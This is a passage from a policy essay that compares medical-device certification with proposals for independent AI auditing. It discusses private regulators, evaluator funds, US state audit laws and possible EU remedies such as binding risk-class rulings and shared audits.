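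Random audits help where each client makes thousands of decisions, as a bank or a large employer does, but they help much less with rare disasters. For the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether a testing company's work "warrants high confidence" that the model is safe. The group would be judging methods instead of results, as governments did, often badly, when they designated device certifiers. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so losing one client could ruin a private regulator. Hiring software, which has many vendors and measurable effects on applicants, looks like a better place to try private regulators.

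Hadfield and Clark cite the effort since 1992 to harmonise device rules as a failure. That is roughly right for risk classes, but the shared factory audit works and resembles their proposal.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the choice of evaluator away from AI companies. The companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and its administrator would assign each of them a qualified evaluator. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they check. The researchers work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a funded market, but the device record supports them on this point. A fund for certifiers was one of the ideas Europe did not adopt in its 2017 device law. The proposal would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark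 count on, though competition doesn't seem to have led device certifiers to invent better tests.

American states have started to build parts of such a system. From 2028 Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers by competent, financially independent auditors, but its law names no authority to approve them. California will approve evaluators but won't require any developer to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five evaluators, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. Virginia's law only orders a study, as Kalkar and colleagues show, though CSIS counts the state as having adopted the model. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require audits every six months by licensed evaluators.

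*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) defends voluntary certification as a signal to buyers while laws are still being written. The signal works only if buyers can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. European hospitals couldn't do this for medical devices, because the certifiers kept their files confidential.

### Device remedies for self-assessed AI

Device regulators make joint visits before designating a notified body. A short amendment could extend these visits to AI notified bodies, and Illinois could use something similar for its auditors. But most developers of high-risk AI assess themselves, so rules about certifiers won't affect them. For self-assessed products, officials from two other countries could instead sample the exemptions that providers claim in the EU register and check whether the home authority would have accepted them.

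Disclosure of refused applications has the same difficulty, since a developer that assesses itself never receives a refusal. But a sandbox may have stopped its tests, or South Korea's ministry may have confirmed that its product is high-impact. Regulators could require developers to declare such decisions when they register a product or apply to another sandbox. Risk tiers differ between countries, so a Korean decision wouldn't determine a product's European class, but it would help European authorities choose which products to examine.

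Binding rulings on risk class probably suit AI best, because the developer's main choice is how to classify its own product. South Korea already lets a company ask which class its product falls in. The EU could add a similar procedure for borderline cases, such as the search tool that returns something close to a shortlist. The procedure would need a deadline, because Europe's voluntary procedure for borderline medical devices is slow. The rulings must be public so that competitors with similar products follow them. They must also bind companies that dislike them, because otherwise only firms expecting a favourable ruling would apply.

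Shared audits would be easiest for the few developers of the most capable models, whose duties in Europe and the American states overlap most. An auditor that both sides recognised could check one safety framework against both sets of rules. The EU and the states would first have to agree on who may audit and what counts as a sound test, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that some questions about AI systems still have no reliable test. Like shared audits of device factories, these audits would not change either side's risk tiers.
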